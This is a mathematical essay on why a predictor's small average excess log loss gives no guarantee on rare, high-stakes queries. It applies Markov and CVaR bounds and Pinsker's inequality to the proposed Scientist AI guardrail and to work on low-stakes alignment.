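# Why a small average loss gives no guarantee on rare, high-stakes queries

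## Average loss and errors on single queries

A probabilistic predictor takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Many weather forecasts work this way, and so do language models, which give a probability to every word that could come next. Developers usually judge a predictor by its average loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the answers over a large batch of questions. The average counts each question in proportion to how often it comes up, so a low average may give much less protection than it seems to on very rare, high-stakes queries, where a single bad answer could cause severe harm. This matters for any plan that rests the safety of an AI system on the accuracy of its predictions.

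### Log loss and the target

A query is any question someone asks the predictor, and the query distribution gives the probability of each query. The distribution in training differs from the one in use because developers choose the training questions and users choose the rest. A query class is a set of queries, such as all questions about household chemicals. Its mass, p, is the probability that a random query falls in it.

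Log loss scores an answer once the truth is known. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the true answer, measured in nats. A predictor that gave the true answer a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) credits the rule to the statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1952. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they actually hold (*Proper local scoring rules*, 2011).

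The target is the ideal answer that training aims at, which here is always the Bayesian posterior probability. Computing it means giving every hypothesis about the world a prior weight, reweighting each hypothesis by how well it accounts for the data, and averaging the hypotheses' answers to the query using the new weights. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives the short standard proof that this average minimises expected log loss, whatever the predictor's architecture.

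The table below shows an invented predictor on four yes-or-no queries. The second column gives the query distribution. The target and predictor columns give the probability of "yes", and the losses are in nats.

| Query | Probability of the query | Target | Predictor | Target's expected loss | Predictor's expected loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | 0.600 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.6109 | 0.6118 | 0.001 |
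| Will the parcel arrive on time? | 0.300 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.5004 | 0.5016 | 0.001 |
| Will the home team win? | 0.099 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.6931 | 0.6982 | 0.005 |
| Will these two cleaning products give off a toxic gas if mixed? | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1985 | 2.8485 | 2.650 |
| Average over the query distribution | | | | 0.5855 | 0.5895 | 0.004 |

This predictor's average loss is only 0.7 per cent above the target's. But on the query about the cleaning products, it rates the mixture as almost certainly safe when the evidence strongly suggests it is unsafe.

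### Excess loss

Even the target has an average loss of 0.5855, because nobody can foretell rain or football results with certainty. That part is the target's entropy, and no amount of training removes it. What training can remove is the rest, the excess loss. On a single query, with P for the target's probabilities, Q for the predictor's and a sum over the possible answers y, the excess is

Σ P(y) · [−ln Q(y)] − Σ P(y) · [−ln P(y)] = Σ P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)].

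The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from target to predictor, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the cleaning products, it is 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.95), or 2.65 nats. The predictor's excess loss, ε, is the average of this divergence over the query distribution, which is about 0.004 nats in the table.

Training on ordinary log loss therefore also lowers the divergence, without computing the target. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) built a training method on this fact in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. They draw a task from a prior, sample a dataset from the task, hide some of the labels and score the network's probabilities for the hidden ones. They prove that the loss equals the average divergence from the posterior to the network plus a constant. The constant is again the target's entropy, which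 does not depend on the network, so reducing the loss by one nat also reduces ε by one nat.

The per-query excess is never negative. This follows from the inequality ln u ≤ u − 1. Setting u = Q(y)/P(y), multiplying by P(y) and summing over the answers turns the left side into minus the divergence. The right side becomes at most the sum of the Q's minus the sum of the P's, which is 1 − 1 = 0. So the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only when the predictor matches the target exactly. Every query therefore adds zero or more to ε, so a predictor cannot make up for a terrible answer on one query by beating the target on another.

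This holds for expected loss, where the answers are weighted by the target's own probabilities. On a single rainy day, the predictor in the table has a loss of 1.14 nats and the target 1.20, so the predictor does better by luck. It could also do better systematically over a whole class of queries, if the posterior were wrong about them and the predictor's error happened to move its probabilities closer to the truth. Excess loss measures distance from the posterior, not from the truth, so a predictor with an ε of zero would still reproduce every error that the prior and the data had introduced into its target.

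Learning theorists often compare a trained model with the best model in some limited class, such as all networks of a given size, and then the per-query excess can be negative. For example, if two queries come up equally often, with targets of 0.9 and 0.5, and every model in the class has to give both the same probability, the best model gives 0.7. If training stops at 0.6, the trained model's loss is 0.110 nats higher than the best model's on the first query and 0.067 nats lower on the second, because 0.6 is closer to 0.5. The average difference is only 0.022 nats, since the lower loss on the second query offsets most of the higher loss on the first. The comparison also leaves out the best model's own error on the first query, where its loss is 0.116 nats higher than if it gave the target probability.

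Here ε is always measured against the true target, because Markov's inequality, which yields the critical mass of a query class, applies only to quantities that are never negative. As a result, ε includes error from whatever the architecture cannot represent, as well as from whatever training has not yet learned. Müller and colleagues make a corresponding reservation about their own method, showing that the best network matches the posterior on every query provided that the family of networks contains the posterior.

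A predictor's loss can be measured on a test set, but splitting it into entropy and excess requires knowing the true distribution, which *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) points out is typically unknown. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial tasks simple enough for an exact posterior. In one task, a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has to infer a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs from the pairs it has seen so far. Over 2,000 fresh sequences, its divergence from the exact posterior averaged 0.00082 nats on inputs that were new to the sequence and less than 0.000001 on inputs that had appeared before. On a second task, in which the network tracks a hidden state that changes over time, the figure was 0.00011. (The divergences seem to take the model's distribution first, the reverse of the order in excess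 log loss, so they are a guide to the size of the gap rather than exact values of ε.) The trained networks were very good predictors but still had some error, and in the first task that error was more than 800 times larger on new inputs than on repeated ones.

### The Scientist AI predictor

The difference between a good average and a good answer to a single query matters a great deal for Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The proposal comes from LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. An earlier paper from Bengio's group, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), already treated the Bayesian posterior as the right answer to every query and proposed approximating it with a neural network. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a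 formal safety case. One intended use is as a guardrail, where the predictor estimates how much a proposed output would raise the probability of a specified harm, and the surrounding software withholds the output if the estimate is too high. A guardrail's most serious errors are underestimates of harm, and questions about severe harm may be a small fraction of the queries the predictor answers.

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when the predictor equals the posterior on every query and positive otherwise, but they leave its exact form open. Average excess log loss would qualify as long as every query had a positive probability in training, even if that probability were one in a trillion for some queries. However, a separate coverage requirement in the paper sets a minimum weight for safety-relevant queries as a group.

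No real training run reaches ε = 0, so any deployed predictor will have a positive ε. Bengio and colleagues describe the posterior as an idealised target that is in general intractable. When they say that the predictor "approaches" it, they mean up to an approximation error that depends on the computing budget and on modelling restrictions. They leave the size of that error to future work.

The paper assumes, in Assumption 4.13, that the predictor becomes accurate in deployment, where the distribution of queries may differ from the one used in training. As training continues, the share of deployment queries on which the predictor differs from the posterior by more than a small tolerance shrinks to zero, as does the tolerance itself. This is convergence in probability. It would follow from the requirement on the objective if training drove the objective to its minimum, because the requirement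 also states that any sequence of predictors that does so must converge to the posterior on each query. The assumption is, in effect, that training reaches this minimum in the limit. Neither the assumption nor the requirement includes a rate of convergence, so neither quantifies the error at the point where training stops.

Bengio and colleagues use the assumption to derive a property they call epistemic caution. They pick a level, say 0.2, and consider all the queries on which the predictor gives more than 0.9 while the posterior is below 0.8, or less than 0.1 while the posterior is above 0.2. On these queries the predictor gives a confident answer that the evidence does not support. Each such answer is off by more than 0.1, so once the tolerance falls below 0.1, the assumption forces the share of these queries towards zero. In the table above, the cleaning-product query is the only one,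 with a share of 0.001. A predictor can therefore meet a limit of one in a thousand and still give the unsupported answer every time somebody asks that query.

In Remark 4.15, Bengio and colleagues call their guarantee "distributional" and concede that, after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some low-probability queries. They compare these queries to untested regimes where a well-established scientific theory turns out to fail. They expect such queries to become rarer as training proceeds, and suggest that safety-critical applications may call for conservatism, such as wider confidence intervals. That seems sensible, but an interval wide enough to include both 0.95 and 0.05 would provide very little information.

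The paper's safety theorem does not provide this guarantee, because it concerns errors that line up across many queries to cause harm, not accidental one-off mistakes. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also states this limit, and says the safety argument rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. There is also no full system to examine yet. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether language models' probability judgments are consistent, notes that current frontier models receive no training of this kind.

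The arithmetic does not have to wait for one. For any query class of mass p, the average splits into two parts:

ε = p · (average excess inside the class) + (1 − p) · (average excess outside it).

In the table, the class with the cleaning-product query contributes 0.001 · 2.65 = 0.00265 nats, about two thirds of ε, which a careful developer might notice. Suppose instead that the query came up once in a million times and the football question became more common by the same amount. Then ε would be 0.0014 nats whether the predictor gave the dangerous answer or a perfect one, and the two values would differ only in the sixth decimal place. What can anyone conclude about one chosen class of queries from a small positive ε?

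## The Markov bound and where it stops giving information

A small ε guarantees that the predictor answers most of the class well if the class is common, but it guarantees nothing if the class is rare enough. A single division gives the point where the guarantee ends. The calculation uses an error threshold, a, which is the per-query excess loss at or above which an answer counts as bad. It also depends on the query distribution, which here means the one over which the developer averages the loss. The examples assume that users' queries follow the same distribution.

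Suppose a predictor has an ε of 0.001 nats and its developer sets a at 0.1 nats. If the target for a yes-or-no question is 0.5, an answer of 0.29 has an excess loss of about 0.1 nats. How to choose a is a separate problem. One in 100,000 queries is about whether two household products give off a toxic gas when mixed. These figures are invented. The predictor would be very good, with an ε about the size of the gap that Agarwal and colleagues measured on new inputs in their artificial mapping task.

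### The proof

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be much larger than its average. If the average income in a town is £30,000 and nobody has a negative income, at most a tenth of the residents can earn £300,000 or more. If more of them did, their incomes alone would push the average above £30,000.

For excess loss, write X(q) for the per-query excess on query q. Let B be the set of queries on which X(q) is at least a, and let 1_B(q) equal 1 if q is in B and 0 if it is not. The proof takes two lines:

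a · 1_B(q) ≤ X(q) for every query q.

a · P(B) ≤ ε, and therefore P(B) ≤ ε/a.

If the answer to q is bad, the left side of the first line is a, and X(q) is at least a by definition. Otherwise, the left side is 0, and X(q) is never negative. Averaging both sides over the query distribution gives the second line, where P(B) is the share of queries with bad answers. In the example, this share is at most 0.001/0.1, or 1 per cent. With a billion queries a day, up to 10 million answers could still be bad.

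The proof uses only the facts that X is never negative and that its average is ε. It assumes nothing about the architecture, the training data or the source of the errors, so the bound holds for every predictor. For the same reason, the bound gives no information about which queries get the bad answers.

### From all queries to one class

The bad answers inside a class are some of the bad answers overall, so they too make up at most ε/a of all queries. Dividing by the class's mass, p, turns this into a share of the class. No failure rate can exceed 1, so

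class failure rate ≤ min(1, ε/(a · p)).

The right-hand side equals 1 exactly when p is at most ε/a. This threshold, ε/a, is the critical mass. For any class at or below it, the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. In the example, the critical mass is 1 per cent. Up to 1 per cent of all queries can get bad answers, so if a class makes up 1 per cent of queries or less, every query in it could get a bad answer.

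The table shows how the bound changes with the mass of the class, for ε = 0.001 and a = 0.1.

| Class mass (p) | Highest possible class failure rate | Loss used if the whole class fails (a · p) | ε needed to guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
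| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 100% | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |

The household-product questions, in the last row, are a thousand times rarer than the critical mass. Without the cap at 1, the bound on their failure rate would be 100,000 per cent. If the predictor gets every one of them wrong by exactly 0.1 nats, this adds 0.000001 nats to the average, a thousandth of ε. At a billion queries a day, that would be 10,000 bad answers a day about toxic gas.

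To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 per cent on this class, the developer would need an ε of 0.00000001, 100,000 times smaller than the one in the example. Even then, up to 100 of the day's 10,000 answers could be bad. Guaranteeing at most one bad answer a day would take an ε of 0.0000000001.

This is one case of a familiar problem with averages. Holland and Tanabe (2021) point out in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* that good performance in machine learning usually means a small average test loss, which guarantees nothing about other aspects of performance. Their examples include rare catastrophic events and very unbalanced data, where a classifier with the lowest possible error rate can still do very poorly on the minority class. If a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, a medical test that always comes back negative is right 99.999 per cent of the time.

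### A predictor that reaches the bound

Although Markov's inequality is crude, it gives the sharpest bound possible from ε, a and p alone, because there are possible predictors whose failure rate equals the bound.

Suppose a class has mass p, at or below the critical mass ε/a, and a predictor matches the target on every query outside the class. On each query inside it, the predictor's probability is far enough from the target to make the excess loss ε/p. Since p is at most ε/a, this excess is at least a, so every answer in the class is bad. Yet the average excess loss over all queries is only p · (ε/p) = ε. On a yes-or-no question, the predictor can always reach this excess loss, because the excess grows without limit as the probability it gives to an answer that could be true approaches 0.

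For a class above the critical mass, choose a part of it with mass ε/a, give every query in that part an excess of exactly a, and match the target everywhere else. The average is again ε, and the class failure rate is ε/(a · p). (This assumes that the class has enough different queries to contain a part of that size.)

In the example, ε/p is 100 nats. If the true answer is certain given the evidence, a loss that large would require the predictor to give it a probability of about 4 in 10^44. Such a low probability seems implausible and may be impossible, because Bengio and colleagues store each of the predictor's probabilities with a fixed number of bits. With 16 bits, the smallest positive probability is 1 in 65,536, which limits the loss on any query to 11.1 nats.

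This doesn't protect the class, however, because an excess of 0.1 nats is enough to make an answer bad. A predictor could have an excess of 0.1 nats on every household-product query and spread the remaining 0.000999 nats of the average evenly over all other queries, at just under 0.001 nats each. This predictor also has an ε of 0.001, but it fails on the whole class while making only the small errors expected of a good predictor on all other queries. Whether training tends to produce such predictors is an empirical question that the value of ε does not settle.

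### The worst share of queries

A class contributes p times its average excess to ε, and the other queries contribute at least zero. The average excess inside the class is therefore at most ε/p, with equality when all the excess falls in the class. Markov's inequality, applied to the class alone, then gives a failure rate of at most ε/(a · p), the same bound as before.

The average excess on the household-product questions could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 nats. A predictor that answered 0.5 to every yes-or-no question would never have an excess above 0.69 nats. So for any class rarer than about 1 query in 700, an ε of 0.001 gives a weaker guarantee than answering 0.5 every time.

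Financial analysts call the mean of the worst p share of outcomes the conditional value at risk. At a level of 5 per cent, for instance, it is the average loss on an investment in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, apply it to machine learning. They ask how high a model's average loss can be on any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data, and they use a known theorem to show that the answer is the conditional value at risk. For excess loss, with queries in place of people, the theorem reads

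CVaR_p = min over η of { η + (1/p) · E[max(X − η, 0)] },

where E is the average over the query distribution. The best η is the cut-off between the worst p share of queries and the rest. The limit of ε/p follows immediately. Setting η = 0 makes the expression in brackets equal to ε/p, because X is never negative, and the minimum cannot be higher than that. It equals ε/p only if the predictor has no excess at all outside its worst p share.

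With this approach, nobody has to name the worst class beforehand. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied considerably across groups defined by both age and race, but looking at age and race separately did not reveal this pattern. A predictor's worst queries could likewise share a combination of features that its developer never thought to list.

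When it is hard to choose a share, Li and colleagues suggest fixing an acceptable loss instead and finding the smallest share at which the worst-case average stays within it, which they call a certificate of robustness. If the acceptable loss is a, the certificate is at most ε/a, so the critical mass is the largest certificate that a predictor with a given ε can have. The actual certificate may be much smaller. With an acceptable loss of 0.1, a predictor with an excess of 0.001 on every query has a certificate of 0, because every class of queries averages 0.001. If all of the predictor's excess is on the household-product questions, the certificate is 1 per cent. Both predictors have an ε of 0.001, so distinguishing them requires data on how the excess varies between queries.

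Li and colleagues consider fairly large groups. For the warfarin data, they suggest a share of 5 per cent, the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 and over. In the example, a class of that size is above the critical mass, and its failure rate can be at most 20 per cent. The household-product questions are 5,000 times rarer than a class of that size.

### Bounds from higher moments

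Statisticians often sharpen Markov's inequality by applying it to a power of the quantity. If a developer knows the average of X^k for some k above 1, called the kth moment, then the share of bad answers is at most

P(X ≥ a) = P(X^k ≥ a^k) ≤ E[X^k] / a^k.

With the kth moment, the critical mass becomes E[X^k]/a^k, which can be far below ε/a. But this needs an upper limit on E[X^k], which ε does not provide. If the excess is 0.001 on every query, the average square is 0.000001, and dividing by a² = 0.01 lowers the critical mass from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. If the excess is 100 nats on the household-product questions and 0 elsewhere, the average square is 0.1 and the critical mass is 10, so the bound gives no information about any class and is worse than the one from the average alone. The second moment therefore helps only if there is already some reason to think that the predictor's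 errors are not concentrated.

Even the smallest possible second moment would not be enough here. The average square is never smaller than the square of the average, so for an ε of 0.001 the critical mass is at least 0.01 per cent. The household-product questions are ten times rarer than that. A bound on the third moment could still limit how many of them fail. If the developer somehow knew that the average cube was at most 0.000000002, at most 20 per cent of those questions could be failing.

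This is hard to find out. If the predictor fails by 0.1 nats on every question in the class, this adds 0.00000001 to the average cube, five times the developer's limit. But the developer would see this in a random sample of queries only if the sample included some questions from the class, and a developer with enough of those questions could check the answers directly, without using the cubes.

A premise about the tail could also come from studying the network itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from facts about the algorithm a model has learned and a description of the queries it will face. This would let researchers make the estimate without seeing even one failure in a sample. But by ARC's account, several main parts of the method are still missing.

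### Why more training reaches each class but not all of them

Once training lowers ε to f · a · p, a class of mass p has a failure rate of at most f. So if training drives ε towards 0, the failure rate of any fixed class with positive mass also goes to 0. But the required ε is proportional to p, so guaranteeing the same failure rate for a class ten times rarer requires an ε ten times smaller.

It also means that the guarantee takes effect at different points in training for different classes, and may never cover all of them at once. Imagine an infinite list of possible queries, ordered from most to least frequent. At every stage of training, let the predictor match the target on the first part of the list and have an excess of exactly a on the rest, with the cut placed so that the average equals the current ε, or as near to it as the list allows. As ε shrinks, the cut moves down the list,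 and the predictor eventually matches the target on any given query. But at every stage, the queries below the cut form a class on which the predictor always fails. The predictor therefore converges pointwise but not uniformly.

Bengio and colleagues rely on pointwise convergence in one of their accuracy results, which concerns statements whose truth follows from the data. But their main assumption about deployment is that the share of queries with large errors shrinks to 0. The two conditions are equivalent if every query has a positive probability in deployment. Once the share of queries with large errors is smaller than the probability of a particular query, that query cannot have a large error. So this assumption also allows a different waiting time for each query.

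Another part of the paper comes closer to describing a predictor whose training has stopped. It proposes using the predictor's answer to decide whether the posterior lies in some interval, such as below a risk limit, with a safety margin at each end. The decision is then right with probability greater than 1 − β over the queries, where β shrinks as computing power grows. Here β has the same role as the critical mass, because a class with mass below β can consist entirely of queries on which the decision is wrong.

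A common time does exist if the number of queries is finite, because the developer can wait until ε is small enough for the rarest one. Bengio and colleagues limit query length, so with a finite vocabulary the number of queries is finite, but it is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. If only one string in 10^44 were a sensible query, there would still be 10^50 queries, and the rarest would have a probability of at most 10^−50. Ruling out a bad answer to it would require an ε below 10^−51, which no training run will reach.

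### When the total is enough

The bound on the total number of bad answers still holds, whichever queries they fall on. Over N queries, the expected number is at most N · ε/a. If no bad answer costs more than c, the expected cost is at most c · N · ε/a. With a billion queries a day and a cost of at most a penny per bad answer, the example's predictor costs its users no more than £100,000 a day on average. For many products that would be acceptable, and the developer would not need to know which queries got bad answers.

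The total also limits how many rare classes the predictor can fail on. Suppose the developer divides all queries into 100,000 classes of equal mass. Failing on a whole class adds 0.000001 nats to the average loss, so the predictor can fail completely on at most 1,000 of them. A class chosen at random has at most a 1 per cent chance of being one that the predictor fails on completely. This is fairly reassuring about a typical rare class, but the developer didn't choose the household-product questions at random. The 1 per cent applies to them only if whatever makes them dangerous is unrelated to how well the predictor answers them.

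*Low stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the situation in which totals are enough. It calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, taken over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When the system receives unfamiliar inputs, it may do badly for a while, but its developers can retrain it on those inputs before the damage adds up to much.

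Christiano also gives a formal version. An AI makes T decisions in sequence. Let ρ be the largest difference in expected value that any single decision can make if the system behaves well afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before the developers can train on the latest data. The goal is for the total value to be within a constant multiple of ρ · k · √T of what a well-aligned system would achieve. The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρ · k/√T. With ρ and k fixed, it is ten times smaller after a million decisions than after 10,000, so early mistakes matter less and less. Christiano points out that the goal is meaningful only if ρ · k, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one wrong answer could destroy most of what people value, a system could give that answer on its first day and still be within the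 limit.

Standard training methods provably meet a limit of this kind for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and for them Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar. He also warns that AI could still be dangerous even if every decision is low-stakes, because thousands of small changes might worsen people's situation if they cannot understand what an AI system is doing. For the predictor, this could happen if the posterior it imitates were wrong in the same direction on many queries. Excess loss would not reveal this error because it measures distance from the posterior.

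Repeating a question doesn't fix failures that all fall in one class. Voting among several answers helps if the errors are independent, so that the good answers outnumber the bad ones. But the output of the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose depends only on the current query. If its direct answer to a household-product question is bad, asking five times would give the same bad answer five times. Rewording the question would help only if the new wording fell outside the class on which the predictor fails.

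Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) deals with the opposite case, in which some events are so bad that people are unwilling to let them happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He measures performance with two separate numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the reward the system earns if there is none, so that no amount of good ordinary performance can compensate for a catastrophe. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues make the same distinction in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They aim for good average-case performance when no single action is catastrophic, and try to avoid worst-case failures when one could be.

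The household-product questions show that ε gives little information about the first of Christiano's numbers. Suppose each bad answer in the class has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a death. A predictor that fails on the whole class gives 10,000 such answers a day, so the chance of at least one death each day is about 63 per cent. A second predictor could answer all of these questions perfectly and make errors of the same size on 10,000 questions a day about football results. It would have the same ε, but its errors would not kill anyone.

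## How much loss a bad answer costs

The developer in the household-products example set the error threshold a at 0.1 nats. Suppose the evidence puts the risk of toxic gas from some mixture at 1 per cent, and the predictor reports 0.01 per cent. A user who trusts that figure is running a risk a hundred times higher than they think. But the answer's excess loss is only 0.036 nats, so it doesn't count as bad. The critical mass of a query class is ε/a, so the guarantee depends on a as much as on ε, and choosing a sensibly requires knowing how many nats of excess loss a given error in probability adds.

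### From probability to nats

On a yes-or-no question, let P be the target's probability of "yes" and Q the predictor's. The per-query excess loss is the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P, Q) = P · ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) · ln[(1 − P)/(1 − Q)].

To see how it grows, start with an answer equal to P and move it gradually to Q. As the answer passes a point t, the excess loss rises at a rate of |t − P| / [t(1 − t)]. The product t(1 − t) is never more than 1/4, so the rate is never less than 4 · |t − P|. Adding this up over the whole move gives

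D(P, Q) ≥ 2δ², where δ = |P − Q|.

By Pinsker's inequality for yes-or-no questions, an error in the predicted probability adds at least twice its square to the expected loss, in nats. An error of 0.1 therefore adds at least 0.02 nats, whatever the target is. *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) uses probabilities close to one half to show that no constant larger than 2 would hold. For example, answering 0.4 when the target is 0.5 adds 0.0204 nats, barely more than the minimum.

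Errors near 0 or 1 can add far more loss than the minimum. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves a sharper lower bound, due to Ordentlich and Weinberger, which implies an added loss of at least δ² · ln(1/Q). For an answer of Q = 0.001, that is about 6.9δ². The added loss has no upper limit. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) notes that two distributions can be almost identical and still have an infinite divergence. This happens when the predictor gives a probability of 0 to an outcome that has a tiny positive probability under the target.

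The Brier score, the main alternative to log loss, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. The same is true of log loss, but an error of δ in the prediction raises the expected Brier score by exactly δ², whatever the true probability is. By Pinsker's inequality, a predictor whose average excess log loss ε is 0.001 nats has an average excess Brier loss of at most 0.0005.

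The table gives the cost of several errors. Each row's critical mass is calculated with ε = 0.001 nats and *a* equal to the cost of that row's error. A class with this mass or less could have that error on every query.

| Target | Answer | Excess log loss (nats) | Critical mass | Excess Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Off by 0.1 | At least 0.02 | At most 5% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.036% | 0.249 |
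| 1% | 10% | 0.071 | 1.4% | 0.0081 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.014 | 7.1% | 0.000081 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.036 | 2.8% | 0.000098 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000036 | 100% | 0.000000000001 |

Reporting 0.1 per cent when the target is 50 per cent produces a large loss, so an ε of 0.001 limits this error to about 1 query in 2,800. Reporting 0.01 per cent when the target is 1 per cent produces 76 times less loss, so the same ε allows this error on up to 1 query in 36.

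The Brier score is even less sensitive to errors of the second kind. A predictor could report 0.01 per cent for a 1 per cent risk on every query and still have an average excess Brier loss below 0.0005. *The problem with the Brier score* recommends replacing it with scores based on likelihood, such as log loss, partly because they penalise forecasts of 0 and 1 appropriately. Log loss seems better for a guardrail, but it still penalises understating a small risk only lightly.

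### Why understating a small risk is cheap

If a mixture gives off toxic gas in 1 case out of 100, the predictor that reports 0.01 per cent has a loss 4.6 nats higher than the target's in that one case. In the other 99 cases, its loss is slightly lower than the target's because it gave a higher probability to the harmless outcome. On average, its loss is 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats higher than the target's. Lowering the reported probability by another factor of ten, to 0.001 per cent, adds only 0.023 nats to this average.

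Understating a small risk P by a factor of m adds roughly P · (ln m − 1 + 1/m) to the loss, and overstating it by the same factor adds roughly P · (m − 1 − ln m). Understating a risk a hundredfold therefore adds about 3.6P. If P is below about 1 in 3,600, this is less than 0.001 nats, so a predictor with an ε of 0.001 could understate every such risk a hundredfold, even if it never received any other kind of query. Overstating a risk by the same factor adds more loss. Reporting 10 per cent for a 1 per cent risk adds five times as much as reporting 0.1 per cent, although a guardrail's most serious errors are underestimates.

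Pinsker's inequality gives only a weak lower bound on the loss here. For a 1 per cent risk reported as 0.01 per cent, the bound is 0.0002 nats, while the exact divergence is 185 times larger. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the exact divergence gives much tighter bounds than Pinsker's inequality when probabilities are small. But even the exact divergence falls in proportion to the risk.

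This depends on the choice of loss. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study a family of losses that grow at a rate of |t − P| · t^(−α) as the answer t moves away from the target P. Misstating a risk by a fixed factor then produces a loss proportional to P^(2−α). An α of 0 gives squared error, where the same relative error produces a hundred times less loss when the risk is ten times smaller. Log loss behaves like α = 1 near zero, so the error produces ten times less loss. At α = 2, the loss depends only on the factor. Parulekar and Liu also prove that understating a risk produces more loss than overstating it by the same factor only if α is above 3/2.

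Wu and Hilton (2024) chose the loss at α = 2, called Itakura–Saito loss, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated the probability that a small language model would output a particular token on random inputs, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Errors of that size would have added almost nothing to a squared-error loss. Under Itakura–Saito loss, understating any probability a hundredfold gives a loss of 94.4, while overstating it a hundredfold gives a loss of 3.6.

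The choice of loss can change which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu compared a new estimator with an older one that tends to overestimate, on models with one, two and four layers. The new estimator did better on two of the models and about equally well on the third when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. The older estimator could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

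A developer could in principle train a predictor on Itakura–Saito loss, because it is also a proper scoring rule. On a yes-or-no question about harm, the loss would be ln Q, plus 1/Q if the harm occurred. But if the predictor rated a harm at 1 in a million and the harm then occurred, that one example would add a million to the total loss, which would probably make training very noisy. The loss is also undefined when the answer is 0. Parulekar and Liu fix this by adding a small constant to t, which causes some distortion for the very smallest risks.

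### The cost of unwarranted confidence

The same calculation applies to epistemic caution, the limit Bengio and colleagues derive on confident answers that the evidence does not support. At a general level ρ, their Definition 4.2 includes every query where Q is below ρ/2 and P is above ρ, or where Q is above 1 − ρ/2 and P is below 1 − ρ.

The divergence grows as the answer and the target move apart, so the cheapest errors in the set have a target just above ρ and an answer just below ρ/2. With ρ = 0.01, such an error costs

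0.01 · ln 2 + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.995) = 0.0019 nats.

An ε of 0.001 therefore allows about half of all queries to be in the set. At ρ = 0.2, an error adds at least 0.044 nats of loss, so at most 2.3 per cent of queries can be in the set. For small ρ this minimum is about 0.19ρ, so once ρ is below about 0.005, every query could be in the set.

That is less serious than it sounds, because the errors with the smallest loss are mild. With an ε of 0.001, half of all queries could be in the set if the predictor reported 0.5 per cent for risks of 1 per cent, an error that would matter for some decisions and not others. The set also includes answers of 0.4 per cent where the posterior is 50 per cent. Each of these adds 2.07 nats of loss, so the same ε limits them to about 1 query in 2,000. A single bound for the whole set has to use the loss of its mildest errors, so a developer worried about the worst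 ones should bound them separately.

Bengio and colleagues argue from convergence and do not make this calculation. These figures apply only if the training objective is average log loss and the training and deployment queries have the same distribution. The second condition is needed because the paper averages the objective over training queries but measures the set over deployment queries. If the queries in the set were ten times more common in deployment than in training, the limit on their share would be ten times higher.

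The definition also has a version for a predictor whose training has stopped, which caps the share of queries in the set. To guarantee a cap of one in a million at ρ = 0.01, the Markov bound would require an ε below 0.000000002 nats.

### Choosing the threshold from the decision

Whether an error matters depends on how someone uses the answer. Suppose a guardrail blocks an output when the predicted risk of harm reaches some threshold, θ. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) gives the usual formula for the best threshold, which is the loss from an unnecessary block divided by the sum of the losses from an unnecessary block and a missed harm. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary block, θ should be 1 per cent, and if it is 9,999 times as bad, 0.01 per cent.

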